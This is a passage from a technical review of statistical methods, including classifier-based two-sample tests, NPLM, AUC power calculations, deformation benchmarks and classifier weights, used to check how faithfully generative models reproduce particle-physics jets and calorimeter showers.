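Overfitting makes *t* positive even for a perfect generator. The p-value is still valid because the analyst retrains the classifier for every toy, so the toys' values of *t* have the same bias.

Grosso and colleagues argue that a likelihood-ratio test requires scoring the same events used for training, because it compares the null hypothesis with the alternative that best fits the data under test. When they instead trained on half of the tested events and scored the other half, the test lost power on every benchmark they tried, about as much as when they discarded half of the tested events. A real defect shifts *t* in proportion to the number of scored events, so scoring half of them halves the shift.

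Cross-validation could recover the lost events. *Neural-network-powered new-physics searches by predictive goodness of fit* (Lei, 2026) splits the data into ten folds and scores each with a function trained on the other nine. Lei then subtracts the value expected under the null hypothesis and divides by an estimated standard deviation. The result should follow a standard normal distribution, so calibration should need no toys. In a one-dimensional benchmark, the false-alarm rate was between 3% and 7% for a nominal 5%. For simulated two-lepton events, the test was less sensitive than NPLM to a narrow peak and more sensitive to a broad distortion. The test depends on a variance correction that Lei has checked by simulation, but no limit theorem for it exists yet. Without the correction, the neural-network version gave false alarms at 1.5 to 2 times the nominal rate.

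### The unexplained chi-squared shape

In many studies, NPLM's toy values closely follow a chi-squared distribution. Wilks' theorem predicts this shape for ordinary likelihood-ratio tests in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter in the alternative. Grosso and colleagues show an example in which the toy values from a neural network with 96 parameters resemble a chi-squared distribution with 96 degrees of freedom.

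Lei explains why the theorem is unlikely to apply. Under the null hypothesis, the parameters in the network's hidden layers have no effect on the likelihood, and clipping pushes others to the edge of their allowed range. The theorem excludes both situations. Users of the network version also choose the clipping range so that the toys match the expected curve, which makes the agreement less surprising.

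For kernels, analysts fit the number of degrees of freedom to the toys, and it does not equal the number of weights. Letizia and colleagues obtained 9.6 degrees of freedom in a one-dimensional example with 3,000 centres. They also found that the chi-squared shape broke down when the reference sample was smaller than the tested one. In *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025) obtained 98.3 in four dimensions with 10,000 centres, and say that they do not clearly understand why the chi-squared shape appears.

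Cappelli and colleagues nevertheless take their p-values from the fitted curve, because the generators they test are too imperfect for the p-values to be measured directly with toys. Their jet study used 200 toys per sample size, which alone cannot establish a significance above 2.6. They compare each fitted curve with the toys using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but Lei points out that this test is most sensitive near the centre of a distribution and has little sensitivity in the tail. A reported significance of 10 is therefore strong evidence of a defect, but its exact value is an extrapolation.

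### Normalizing flows trained on Gaussian mixtures

Cappelli and colleagues first tested generators on data whose true distribution they knew. They built mixtures of three Gaussians with random centres and widths in 4, 8, 20 and 30 dimensions. For each mixture, they trained three normalizing flows with the same architecture on 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 events. Each test compared a sample of 10,000 events with 100,000 reference events.

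The table gives the median significance over repeated tests. The first number in each cell is for generated events tested against a reference sample from the true mixture. The second is for the reverse, with events from the true mixture tested against a reference sample from the flow.

| Training events | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.9 / 7.3 | 8.9 / 6.8 | 14.5 / 10.2 | 15.0 / 9.8 |
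| 200,000 | 4.8 / 3.0 | 9.9 / 6.3 | 6.5 / 4.1 | 7.3 / 4.9 |
| 500,000 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 1.1 | 2.1 / 0.9 | 3.1 / 1.8 |

Individual results scatter by about 1 around these medians. More training data generally made the flows harder to distinguish from the truth. In eight dimensions, though, the flow trained on 200,000 events did no better than the one trained on 100,000 when the true mixture was the reference. Each cell describes a single trained flow, so one unlucky training run could explain this.

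Even the best flow fails the test when the tested sample is large enough. For the same four-dimensional flow, trained on 500,000 events, the median significance rose from 0.4 with 5,000 tested events to 1.9 with 10,000, 3.7 with 20,000 and 5.9 with 40,000.

The formula for *t* accounts for most of this growth. A chi-squared distribution with 98.3 degrees of freedom has a standard deviation of 14. A significance of 1.9 corresponds to *t* ≈ 127, which is 29 above the mean. If this excess doubles with each doubling of the tested sample and the null distribution stays the same, the significance should be about 3.5 for 20,000 events and 6.3 for 40,000, close to the measured values. For 5,000 events, the same estimate gives 1.0, somewhat above the measured 0.4.

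### Why swapping the samples changes the result

With the flow as the reference, the significances for the same four sample sizes were 0.4, 1.0, 1.9 and 4.1. Cappelli and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because generators often produce some events in regions where the true distribution has almost none. These events stand out when they are in the tested sample. When the generated sample is the reference, the tested sample has almost no events in those regions, and the test can detect only their absence.

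Suppose a region contains 0.1% of generated events but only 0.001% of true ones, and the generator is otherwise accurate. Among 10,000 generated events tested against a true reference, about ten fall in the region. The density there is 100 times too high, so each of the ten adds 2 log 100 ≈ 9.2 to *t*. After subtracting the reference term, the region contributes about 72. If the generator supplies the reference instead and true events are tested, the analyst expects ten events in the region and finds 0.1 on average, which adds only about 19 to *t*. If a generator left out part of the true distribution, the contribution to *t* would be larger with the generator as the reference.

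Using the true distribution as the reference also has a practical advantage, because the same set of toys can be reused for every generator. Using the generator as the reference requires new toys for each one, but it suits cases where true events are scarce, since a generator can produce a large reference sample with little compute.

### Jets from FlowSim

Cappelli and colleagues then applied the test to FlowSim, a published generator based on normalizing flows and flow matching. FlowSim generates jets from collisions that create a pair of top quarks, each jet described by 16 quantities, including its momentum, its mass, its number of constituents and the outputs of algorithms that identify its origin. The reference sample, FullSim, comes from a conventional event generator followed by a simplified detector model rather than Geant4, so the test does not show how well FlowSim would reproduce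 a full detector simulation.

Each test used a reference sample of one million jets. The table gives the median significance over 40 repetitions.

| Tested jets | FullSim as reference | FlowSim as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 20,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50,000 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 100,000 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| 200,000 | 11.8 | 11.2 |

FlowSim is hard to distinguish from FullSim with 10,000 jets but easy with 100,000. Cappelli and colleagues estimate that the median significance reaches 3 at about 40,000 jets and 5 at about 70,000 when FullSim is the reference. As before, swapping the samples lowers the significance, but by less than the scatter between repetitions. If their explanation of the asymmetry is right, FlowSim places few jets in regions that FullSim leaves nearly empty.

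### What the learned function revealed

The trained *f* also indicates which events caused a rejection. Cappelli and colleagues convert it to a score between 0 and 1, with values near 1 where the tested sample has too many events and near 0 where it has too few. They compare the scores with those from toys, because overfitting produces some high scores even for a perfect generator.

They demonstrated this on two of the four-dimensional flows, trained on 100,000 and 500,000 events, rather than on FlowSim. Both flows had more high scores than the toys, and the excess was larger for the flow with less training data. Neither showed strong evidence of regions with too few events, which fits the explanation for the effect of swapping the samples. Judging by the 1% of generated events with the highest scores, the weaker flow mainly misplaced events in the tails of the distribution and got the correlations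 there wrong. For the better flow, the top 1% were spread more evenly, and Cappelli and colleagues attribute most of those high scores to statistical fluctuations.

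## How small a defect the test can detect

Whether a generator such as FlowSim passes a test depends on the number of events as well as the generator's quality, so the analyst needs to know how large a defect must be for the test to probably detect it. Theory gives this size for held-out accuracy. For other tests, physicists distort a reference sample by known amounts and find the smallest distortion that the test rejects.

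### Power of the accuracy test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive the power from two normal distributions. Suppose the trained classifier has a true accuracy of ½ + ε, and the analyst scores *n* held-out events in total. With the null distribution given earlier, the test rejects above ½ + *z*<sub>α</sub>/(2√*n*), where *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. For the faulty generator, the measured accuracy has mean ½ + ε and standard deviation √(¼ − ε²)/√*n*. The probability that it exceeds the threshold is

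power ≈ Φ[(ε√*n* − *z*<sub>α</sub>/2) / √(¼ − ε²)].

If the true accuracy is 0.505 and there are 10,000 held-out events, ε√*n* is 0.5 and *z*<sub>α</sub>/2 is 0.82, so the power is Φ(−0.64) ≈ 0.26. The test therefore misses the defect about three times out of four. With 100,000 events, ε√*n* rises to 1.58 and the power to Φ(1.52) ≈ 0.94. The table gives the power for other cases at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

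| True accuracy | 10,000 events | 100,000 events | 1,000,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 7% | 16% | 64% |
| 0.505 | 26% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.510 | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.520 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For small defects, the power depends on ε and *n* only through ε√*n*, so detecting an excess accuracy ten times smaller with the same power takes a hundred times as many held-out events. Detecting an accuracy of 0.505 with 80% power takes about 62,000 events, and reaching a typical significance of 5σ takes 250,000.

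The same reasoning works for the AUC, whose standard deviation under the null hypothesis is about 1/√(6*N*) with *N* held-out events per sample. The test has 80% power when the true AUC is 2.49/√(6*N*) above 0.5. This is an AUC of 0.514 for 5,000 events per sample and 0.5045 for 50,000. The CaloChallenge scored 21,000 photon showers per sample, enough to detect an AUC of 0.507.

These formulas use the accuracy or AUC of the classifier the analyst trained. If that classifier missed the defect, ε is close to zero and more scoring events will not help much.

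### Training events against scoring events

When the number of events is fixed, events used for training can't be used for scoring. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as a trade-off between a larger ε and a larger *n*. A flexible classifier can find complicated differences that a simple one may miss, but it needs more training events. In their experiments, more flexible classifiers did not significantly improve on a network with a single hidden layer of 20 units.

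The earlier example with 368 Gaussian features, one of which is shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the analyst has 20,000 events per sample, trains the same linear classifier on some of them and computes the AUC on the rest.

| Share used for training | Expected significance | Power at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 63% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 77% |
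| 80% | 1.8 | 58% |

An almost even split between training and scoring is best here. With a million events per sample, the best share for training falls to about 21%, because the classifier has already learned most of what it can and extra events help more in scoring. Most of the tests compared earlier used 60–80% of their events for training and only 10–20% for scoring. A neural network that has to learn from voxels or particles may need that many training events, but leaving so few for scoring reduces the test's power to detect a small excess over chance.

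### How much accuracy loses

Some statisticians object that accuracy is a weak statistic even with a suitable classifier. In the simulations of 40 examples mentioned earlier, Rosenblatt and colleagues also shifted every feature of one class by a quarter or a half of a standard deviation. They compared accuracy tests with tests that compare the two sample means directly. The best known is Hotelling's *T*² test, which measures the squared distance between the means after allowing for the features' spreads and correlations. The direct tests had more power, most visibly at the smaller shift and in versions designed for many features. Rosenblatt and colleagues conclude that a classifier's accuracy is the wrong tool if the only aim is to detect a difference.

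They also calculate that an accuracy test based on Fisher's linear discriminant, the standard linear classifier for Gaussian data, would need at least 2π ≈ 6.3 times as many events as Hotelling's test. They derived this factor from formulas in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016). That paper reaches the milder conclusion that accuracy loses only a constant factor compared with the best possible test, however many features there are.

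The expanded, published version, *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021), gives a much smaller loss. The accuracy test has a relative efficiency of 1/√π ≈ 0.564, so it needs about 1.77 times as many events. Both versions consider two Gaussians that differ only in their means, samples of equal size, and a number of features that grows in proportion to the number of events. Both also assume that the ideal classifier is barely better than chance and that the analyst trains on half of the events and scores the other half.

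One of the two causes of the difference between 6.3 and 1.77 is an error in the 2016 paper's variance. Let Ψ be the distance between the means in units of the common spread, *d* the number of features and *n* the number of events from each source. When the defect is small, the best test has an expected excess of *n*Ψ²/√(8*d*) standard deviations. For accuracy, the 2016 paper gives *n*Ψ²/√(16π*d*), which is smaller by a factor of √(2π) ≈ 2.5. But its variance for the average of the two error rates is twice the correct value. With the correct variance, the excess is *n*Ψ²/√(8π*d*) and the factor is √π ≈ 1.77, which agrees with the published version.

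The second cause is that Rosenblatt and colleagues effectively squared the factor of 2.5. Squaring is appropriate when the excess grows as √*n*, but here, for a fixed list of features, it grows as *n*, because more events improve both the training and the scoring. The relevant number for an analyst with a given set of features is therefore 1.77.

This factor is the product of two losses. Splitting the events in half contributes a factor of √2 ≈ 1.41, and reducing each score to "right" or "wrong" contributes another √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. An analyst could avoid almost all of the second loss by using the AUC or the average score.

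Kim, Lee and Lei (2018), in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, propose a statistic that avoids both losses. A regression method estimates the probability *m*(*x*) that an event *x* belongs to one of the samples, say the reference. If reference events make up a fraction π of the pooled events, the statistic is

*T* = (1/*n*) Σ [*m*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − π]²,

where the sum now runs over all *n* pooled events, including those used for training. For a perfect generator, the true probability is π everywhere, so *T* measures how far the estimates depart from a constant. Shuffling the labels and refitting the regression gives its null distribution. With Fisher's linear discriminant as the regression method, the test has the same power as Hotelling's against small shifts of the mean. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a few extreme events cannot dominate the result as they can with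 the log likelihood ratio. The same limit would make the statistic less sensitive to a defect confined to rare events.

Hotelling's test is hard to beat in these comparisons because it is designed to detect differences in means, and the samples differ only in their means. Generated showers can have many other kinds of defect. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's neural-network test did well on more complicated data, conference papers from different research fields. Its power was 100%, to the reported precision, in all five comparisons between fields, which used 138 to 394 held-out papers. MMD calculated from all pairs of papers had a power between 88% and 100%, and the power of a faster approximation fell as low as 24%.

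More general theory also supports classifiers. Kim and colleagues prove that if a classifier's true accuracy stays at least a fixed amount above ½ as the samples grow, the test's power tends to 1. Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy show in *Minimax optimal testing via classification* that accuracy tests can succeed in the worst case with close to the fewest events any test would need. Their setting resembles a generator test because the distributions are available only through simulators.

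Kim and colleagues recommend a specialised statistic when data are scarce and the analyst can say what difference to expect. They recommend a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and structured but the difference is hard to specify. Most generator tests fit the second case. A physicist worried about one known quantity, such as the total energy of a shower, is in the first case and would do better to test that quantity directly.

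### Distorted jets and the supposed insensitivity of classifiers

An early particle physics benchmark, published by Kansal and colleagues in 2022, seemed to show a much more serious weakness. They took simulated gluon jets from JetNet, with transverse momenta of about 1 TeV, and distorted them in seven ways that imitate common faults of generative models. Three distortions reweighted the jets to smear the jet mass distribution, to smear it and shift it upwards, or to remove its tail. The other four changed the particles themselves, by smearing their angles or momenta or raising their momenta.

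Kansal and colleagues trained two classifiers on each distorted sample. The graph network ParticleNet received the particles. A dense network with two hidden layers of 128 units received 36 high-level features called energy flow polynomials, which are sums over a jet's particles that describe how its energy is distributed. They also computed the Fréchet distance from the same 36 features, extrapolated to an infinite sample size to remove its bias. The last column of the table gives its significance, which is the increase over the value for undistorted jets divided by the uncertainty of that value.

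| Distortion | AUC, particles | AUC, high-level features | Fréchet significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass smeared | 0.52 | 0.53 | 580 |
| Mass smeared and shifted | 0.54 | 0.55 | 760 |
| Mass tail removed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 66 |
| All particle features smeared | 0.97 | 0.84 | 610 |
| One particle angle smeared | 0.81 | 0.64 | 103 |
| Particle momenta smeared | 0.93 | 0.74 | 64 |
| Particle momenta shifted | 0.99 | 0.92 | 830 |

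Kansal and colleagues concluded that the classifiers were insensitive to the three distortions of the mass distribution. But they compared a raw AUC with a distance already divided by its uncertainty. They did not measure a null distribution for the AUC, and they noted that the papers that introduced the method did not explain how to obtain one.

The AUCs of 0.52 to 0.55 are probably strong evidence of a defect. Kansal and colleagues used 30% of their jets for validation but do not say how many jets they had. Grossi and colleagues report in *Refereeing the Referees* that JetNet contains 177,252 gluon jets. If Kansal and colleagues used all of them, they had about 53,000 validation jets per sample. With 50,000 per sample, the standard deviation of the AUC is 0.0018, so AUCs of 0.52 and 0.55 are 11 and 27 standard deviations above chance. Even with only 5,000 jets per sample, an AUC of 0.52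 would be 3.5 standard deviations above chance.

These significances are approximate. The published AUCs are the highest that each network reached on its validation jets, which biases them upwards. The distorted jets also came from the same dataset as the undistorted ones, so the two samples may not be independent. But choosing the best of ten independent checkpoints would add only about 1.5 standard deviations, far less than 11. Comparing undistorted samples many times would have shown how much the AUC varies by chance, but Kansal and colleagues report only one such comparison for each classifier, with an AUC of 0.50.

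The removed tail is the only distortion that the classifiers may really have missed. The AUC of 0.50 is rounded to two decimal places, so the unrounded value could be up to 2.7 standard deviations above 0.5. Few jets lie in the tail, and the AUC is poor at detecting defects confined to a small part of the sample. A one-dimensional comparison of the mass distributions detected the missing tail with a significance of 7.

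The very large Fréchet significances also need cautious interpretation. Each comes from a straight-line fit to averages of 20 measurements at each of ten sample sizes, all at least 20,000 jets. The measurements use at least four million draws from fewer than 200,000 jets, so the same jets recur many times and the fit's uncertainty may not include the fluctuations of the dataset itself. Interpreting a significance of 580 also requires assuming that the null distribution is Gaussian far beyond the range anyone could check. The Fréchet distance clearly detected all seven distortions, but its advantage over a properly calibrated classifier is unknown.

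The Fréchet distance also failed on another of Kansal and colleagues' benchmarks, which compared a two-dimensional Gaussian with each of two mixtures of Gaussians that had its mean and covariance. The significances of the Fréchet distance were 1.3 and 0, while those of the Wasserstein distance were 5 and 44.

### The smallest detectable deformation

Large distortions do not distinguish well between tests, because every reasonable test rejects them. *Refereeing the Referees* therefore makes the distortion adjustable. A single number, ε, now sets its size, with ε = 0 meaning no distortion. Grossi and colleagues use seven kinds:

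- a shift of each feature's mean by a random amount between −ε and ε
- an increase of each feature's spread by a random factor between 1 and 1 + ε
- a reshuffling of a fraction ε of each feature's values among the events, which weakens the correlations but preserves every histogram
- raising the size of each value to the power 1 + ε
- raising it to the power 1 − ε
- Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε, added to every value
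- uniform noise between −ε and ε, added to every value

The test's threshold comes from comparing pairs of undistorted samples, 10,000 pairs for Gaussian data and 1,000 for jets. The smallest detectable deformation is the ε at which the average test statistic, over 100 repetitions, equals this threshold. A smaller value means a more sensitive test. At this ε, the statistic exceeds the threshold in about half of the repetitions, so the power is roughly 50%. For 80% or 90% power, the defect must be somewhat larger.

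The 2024 study applied this method to five tests that use no classifier. Four appeared earlier: the sliced Wasserstein distance, the averaged Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the Fréchet distance and MMD. The fifth, which is new, is a sliced Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that averages the statistic over random directions instead of features. For Gaussian data, the exact likelihood ratio shows how well an analyst who knew both densities could do. It is available for only four of the deformations because the density after adding noise or reshuffling has no known formula.

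No test was the most sensitive in every case. The Fréchet distance was up to ten times as sensitive as the others to weakened correlations. For mixtures of Gaussians, the averaged Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was often ten times as sensitive as the others. Grossi and colleagues attribute this to its strong response when one peak gains events at the expense of another. With reshuffling, the averaged Kolmogorov–Smirnov test reached its threshold only at ε above 1, where the procedure has removed all correlations and also starts to widen the features.

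The smallest detectable shift fell roughly as 1/√*n* with sample size, as expected. For 20 correlated Gaussian features, raising the sample size from 20,000 to 50,000 events reduced the smallest mean shift that the averaged Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could detect from 0.070 to 0.048, a factor of 1.45. Exact 1/√*n* scaling would give 1.58, and the difference is within the uncertainties.

### NPLM against simpler tests

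In their 2025 paper, Grossi and colleagues added the kernel version of NPLM to the comparison. Each cell of the table gives the smallest detectable ε at a false-alarm rate of 1%, first for NPLM and then for the best of the five simpler tests in that case. The mixture samples have 50,000 events each, and the others have 20,000. The jets with three features are described by their transverse momentum, direction and mass, and those with 90 features by their 30 leading particles.

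| Deformation | Correlated Gaussians, 20 features | Gaussian mixture, 20 features | Jets, 3 features | Jets, 90 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted means | 0.064 / 0.095 | 0.0029 / 0.0067 | 0.00006 / 0.024 | 0.0029 / 0.017 |
| Larger spreads | 0.017 / 0.036 | 0.0010 / 0.0025 | 0.0004 / 0.040 | 0.014 / 0.028 |
| Weaker correlations | 0.0035 / 0.010 | 0.0020 / 0.0075 | 0.0024 / 0.012 | 0.021 / 0.0052 |
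| Power above 1 | 0.0048 / 0.0069 | 0.00022 / 0.00059 | 0.0033 / 0.041 | 0.034 / 0.024 |
| Power below 1 | 0.0062 / 0.0078 | 0.00023 / 0.00061 | 0.0034 / 0.044 | 0.065 / 0.026 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.11 / 0.25 | 0.041 / 0.0099 | 0.014 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 0.075 |
| Uniform noise | 0.18 / 0.43 | 0.071 / 0.016 | 0.025 / 0.19 | 0.23 / 0.12 |

On the correlated Gaussians, NPLM has the lowest value in every row, usually by a factor of two or three. But for shifted means and the two powers, the best simpler test matches it within the uncertainties. The second number in each cell also overstates how well the simpler tests would do in practice, because an analyst would not know in advance which of the five to choose.

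On the mixture, NPLM is more sensitive to five deformations, but the averaged Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect noise about four times smaller than NPLM can. Noise blurs the narrow peaks in the histograms of individual features, so a test that examines one feature at a time is well suited to detecting it.

With 90 jet features, NPLM detects the smallest defects only for shifted means and larger spreads. The Fréchet distance detects a change in the correlations four times smaller than NPLM can, and it is also more sensitive to both kinds of noise. When the features are raised to a power below 1, NPLM ranks fifth of the six tests at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and last at 5%. Grossi and colleagues' particle-level results therefore do not support their claim that NPLM was consistently best or second best and had no specific failure cases. They acknowledge that its advantage shrinks in high dimensions,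 where kernel methods generally work less well.

NPLM's reported gain on three jet features may be too large to accept as it stands. Its smallest detectable shift is 400 times smaller than that of the best simpler test, which Grossi and colleagues present as proof that the method works on realistic data. With 20,000 jets per sample, the difference between the sample means of a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01 in units of the feature's spread. NPLM's detectable shift of 0.00006 is more than 150 times smaller than that. Even the ideal test could detect such a shift only if the distribution had extremely sharp edges or spikes. NPLM's kernels had a width of 4.2, so if the features were scaled to unit spread, its smooth function could not have resolved such structure. An unintended difference in how the two samples were scaled or stored is one possible explanation.

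The exact likelihood ratio detects deformations about five to seven times smaller than NPLM does on the correlated Gaussians, and about ten times smaller on the mixture. If the smallest detectable deformation falls as 1/√*n*, NPLM would need about 25 times as many events to close a fivefold gap and about 100 times as many to close a tenfold gap. No practical test could fully match the exact ratio with the same number of events, because the exact ratio uses full knowledge of the defect.

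All seven deformations change events throughout the sample. The benchmark therefore leaves out defects confined to rare events, where a likelihood-ratio statistic should have its greatest advantage. It also leaves out the test physicists use most often, a neural network with a held-out AUC. NPLM's results cannot be applied to that test, because NPLM uses a different classifier and a different statistic, and it uses all the events for both training and scoring.

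### The price in computing time

NPLM is much slower than the simpler tests because every evaluation includes training a model. The table gives the average time in seconds for one comparison of two undistorted samples.

| Test | Correlated Gaussians, 20 features | Gaussian mixture, 20 features | Jets, 3 features | Jets, 90 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
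| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Sliced Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| MMD | 0.23 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| NPLM | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

A single NPLM test takes only a few seconds, but calibration requires many of them. For the correlated Gaussians, the 10,000 comparisons that define the null distribution took about 12 hours with NPLM and under two minutes with the averaged Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Choosing NPLM's settings requires further runs, although starting from settings used in earlier studies with similar sample sizes and numbers of features can shorten the search.

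Grossi and colleagues recommend NPLM for the final check of a generator, when sensitivity matters more than speed. For comparing many versions during development, they suggest the averaged Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the sliced Wasserstein distance or the Fréchet distance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test should not be used alone, because it ignores correlations.

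## Finding where a generator fails from the classifier's weights

A p-value shows that a generator is faulty but not which events are wrong. The classifier weight can show this, because it compares the two densities at each event. For samples of equal size and an ideal classifier, the weight is

*w*(*x*) = *C*(*x*)/(1 − *C*(*x*)) = *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*).

A shower with a score of 0.75 has a weight of 3, so Geant4 produces such showers three times as often as the generator. A shower with a score of 0.2 has a weight of 0.25, which means the generator makes four times as many of them as Geant4 does.

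### Reading the distribution of weights

For a good generator, a histogram of the weights has a narrow peak at 1. A tail of large weights comes from regions where the generator produces too few events, and a tail of small weights from regions where it produces too many. Diefenbacher and colleagues expect a good generator's tails to fall off quickly. Noise in the classifier also widens the peak, so comparing two reference samples shows how wide a peak to expect from a perfect generator.

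Among events with weight *w*, the ratio of reference events to generated events is *w*. Events with a weight of 20 are therefore 20 times as common in the reference sample, and events with a weight of 0.05 are 20 times as common in the generated one. An analyst should look for the large-weight tail among reference events and the small-weight tail among generated events.

Suppose that a generator omits a region holding 0.1% of reference events and is otherwise accurate. The events missing from the region go elsewhere, so the ideal weight is 0.999 outside the region and infinite inside it. A reference event in the region outranks every generated event. If the classifier ranks the remaining events at random, the AUC is

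0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005.

With 50,000 held-out events per sample, the classifier's AUC for a perfect generator has a standard deviation of 0.0018. The imperfect generator's expected AUC is 0.3 standard deviations above 0.5, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject it about 9% of the time.

Yet the region holds about 50 reference events and no generated events. If the distributions were equal, each of these events would be equally likely to come from either sample, and the chance that all 50 were reference events would be 2<sup>−50</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. That corresponds to almost eight standard deviations, provided the analyst chose the cut on the weights before looking at the held-out events.

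A real classifier isolates the region less cleanly. If the cut also lets in 50 ordinary events from each sample, the counts become 100 and 50, still an excess of 4.1 standard deviations. If it lets in 450 from each, they become 500 and 450, and the excess falls to 1.6 standard deviations.

The weights of the generated events would not show this fault, because they are all 0.999. The opposite fault, generated events in a region with no reference events, appears only in the weights of the generated events, which are near zero there.

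The classifier should not have trained on the reference events. ATLAS used ten-fold cross-validation in *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H\*→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2024) because networks evaluated on their own training events give overconfident density ratios for rare events.

### From weights to physical causes

Das and colleagues used the weights to diagnose three kinds of generated data: jets with deliberately distorted masses, calorimeter showers, and collisions that produce a Z boson and jets. In each case they selected events from the tails of the weight distribution and plotted their physical properties. They took small-weight events from the generated sample and, for the Z boson collisions, also took large-weight events from the reference sample.

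| Data | AUC | Cuts on the weight | What the selected events have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jets, heaviest removed | 0.495 | Above 1.05 | High mass |
| Jets, masses smeared | 0.522 | Below 0.9 | Very low or very high mass |
| Jets, masses shifted | 0.543 | Below 0.9, above 1.1 | Opposite ends of the mass range |
| Photon showers | 0.543 | Below 0.6, above 1.6 | Few active voxels, or a late start |
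| Charged-pion showers | 0.648 | Below 0.3, above 2 | Wrong energies and numbers of active voxels |
| Z boson and two jets, older generator | 0.635 | Below 0.8, above 1.4 | Sides and centre of the Z mass peak |
| Z boson and three jets, newer generator | 0.590 | Below 0.2, above 3 | Two jets close together |

**Jets.** The first distortion removed all jets above a certain mass, much like the missing region in the example. The ideal weight jumps from just below 1 to infinity at the cut-off. The trained classifier smoothed out this jump, but its weights still had a tail above 1 that contained only undistorted jets. A cut at 1.05 was enough to find the missing masses.

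With 50,000 validation jets per sample, the AUC of 0.495 for this distortion is 2.7 standard deviations below chance, which suggests that the samples were not independent. Das and colleagues used 300,000 jets in total, but JetNet has only about 177,000 gluon jets. If they used gluon jets, as Kansal and colleagues had done, many jets must have appeared more than once. The claim by Das and colleagues that the AUC misses a removed tail is right in principle, but this value is weak evidence for it.

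The other two distortions multiplied each jet's mass by a random factor. Smearing the masses by 25% produced a long tail of small weights, because it created too many jets with very low or very high masses. Raising the masses by about 10% gave the weight distribution tails of similar size on both sides. Das and colleagues write that the shifted sample had too many light jets and too few heavy ones, but an upward shift should do the reverse.

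**Showers.** The generator was a normalizing flow for a simplified calorimeter with three layers, numbered 0 to 2. Photon showers with anomalous weights fell into three groups:

- Showers with a few faint voxels in layers 0 and 1 and nothing in layer 2 had large weights, so the generator made too few of them.
- Showers that looked the same in layers 0 and 1 but had a single active voxel in layer 2 had small weights, so the generator made too many.
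- Showers with very little energy in layer 0 and more than usual in layer 2 also had large weights.

Das and colleagues think the first two groups both come from the noise they added to the voxels during training, because a little noise near the energy threshold can change whether a voxel counts as active. The third group consists of showers that start late. A photon must turn into an electron and a positron before the cascade begins, so it can cross layer 0 while depositing almost no energy, whereas a positron radiates from the start. The corresponding positron showers did deposit energy in layer 0.

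The pion generator needed corrections almost everywhere, which made its faults harder to separate. It produced some energies below the true minimum, too many showers with no energy in the last two layers, and too few showers with many active voxels. Das and colleagues suggested changing the noise or training without it.

The older generator of Z boson events made the muon pair's mass peak too wide. The weights were about 1.5 at the centre of the peak and 0.6–0.8 on its sides. Since more events lay on the sides, the weight distribution peaked below 1, whereas for the smeared jets it peaked above 1. The same kind of fault can therefore produce different weight distributions, so an analyst has to look at the physical variables to identify the fault.

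The newer generator reproduced the mass peak well. In three-jet events, its main error was in the angular distance between jets. It made too few pairs at distances of 0.4 to 1.5, where jets tend to cluster, and some pairs closer than 0.4, where the reference has none. Among two- and three-jet events with weights below 0.06, at least 95% had a pair closer than 0.4.

Das and colleagues then plotted the other variables for the events in the tails and found two more faults, in the direction and mass of the third jet. Physicists do not usually check this mass when they test such generators. To find the causes, Das and colleagues trained a Bayesian version of the generator, which estimates its own uncertainty. The estimated uncertainty covered the errors in the third jet, which suggests a shortage of training data. It did not cover the error in the angular distances, so they suspect the network's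 design prevents it from learning that structure.

A cut on the weights identifies suspicious events. To find suspicious variables, one can use SHAP, a standard method for explaining a network's output, which divides each classifier score into contributions from the individual features. *Shower Shapes and Data-Driven Simulation Studies using a Highly Granular Crystal ECAL* (2026) applied SHAP to a classifier with an AUC of about 0.6 and found that the most important features were the energies in the first two layers and in the centre of the calorimeter.

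### Checking the weights

*Reweighting and Analysing Event Generator Systematics by Neural Networks on High-Level Features* (2025) notes that errors in learned weights can come from limited sample sizes and from classifiers whose design or settings keep them from reaching the true density ratio.

The first is probability calibration. The analyst groups held-out events by weight and counts how many in each group come from each sample. With equal sample sizes, a group with weights near 1.5 should contain 600 reference events for every 400 generated ones. If it contains 550 reference events and 450 generated ones, the true ratio is 1.22, and the classifier is overconfident.

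Most of Das and colleagues' classifiers passed this check. The possible exception was the positron classifier at small weights. It still picked out the badly modelled showers, but it may have given them weights that were too extreme. Such weights are useful for locating a fault but risky for correcting it.

A classifier that gives every event a score of ½ is perfectly calibrated but detects no difference between generated and reference events. The second check, the closure test, can expose this failure, because constant weights don't correct any disagreement between the generated and reference histograms. After reweighting, Das and colleagues' generated events reproduced the Z mass peak and the distributions of the third jet's direction and mass.

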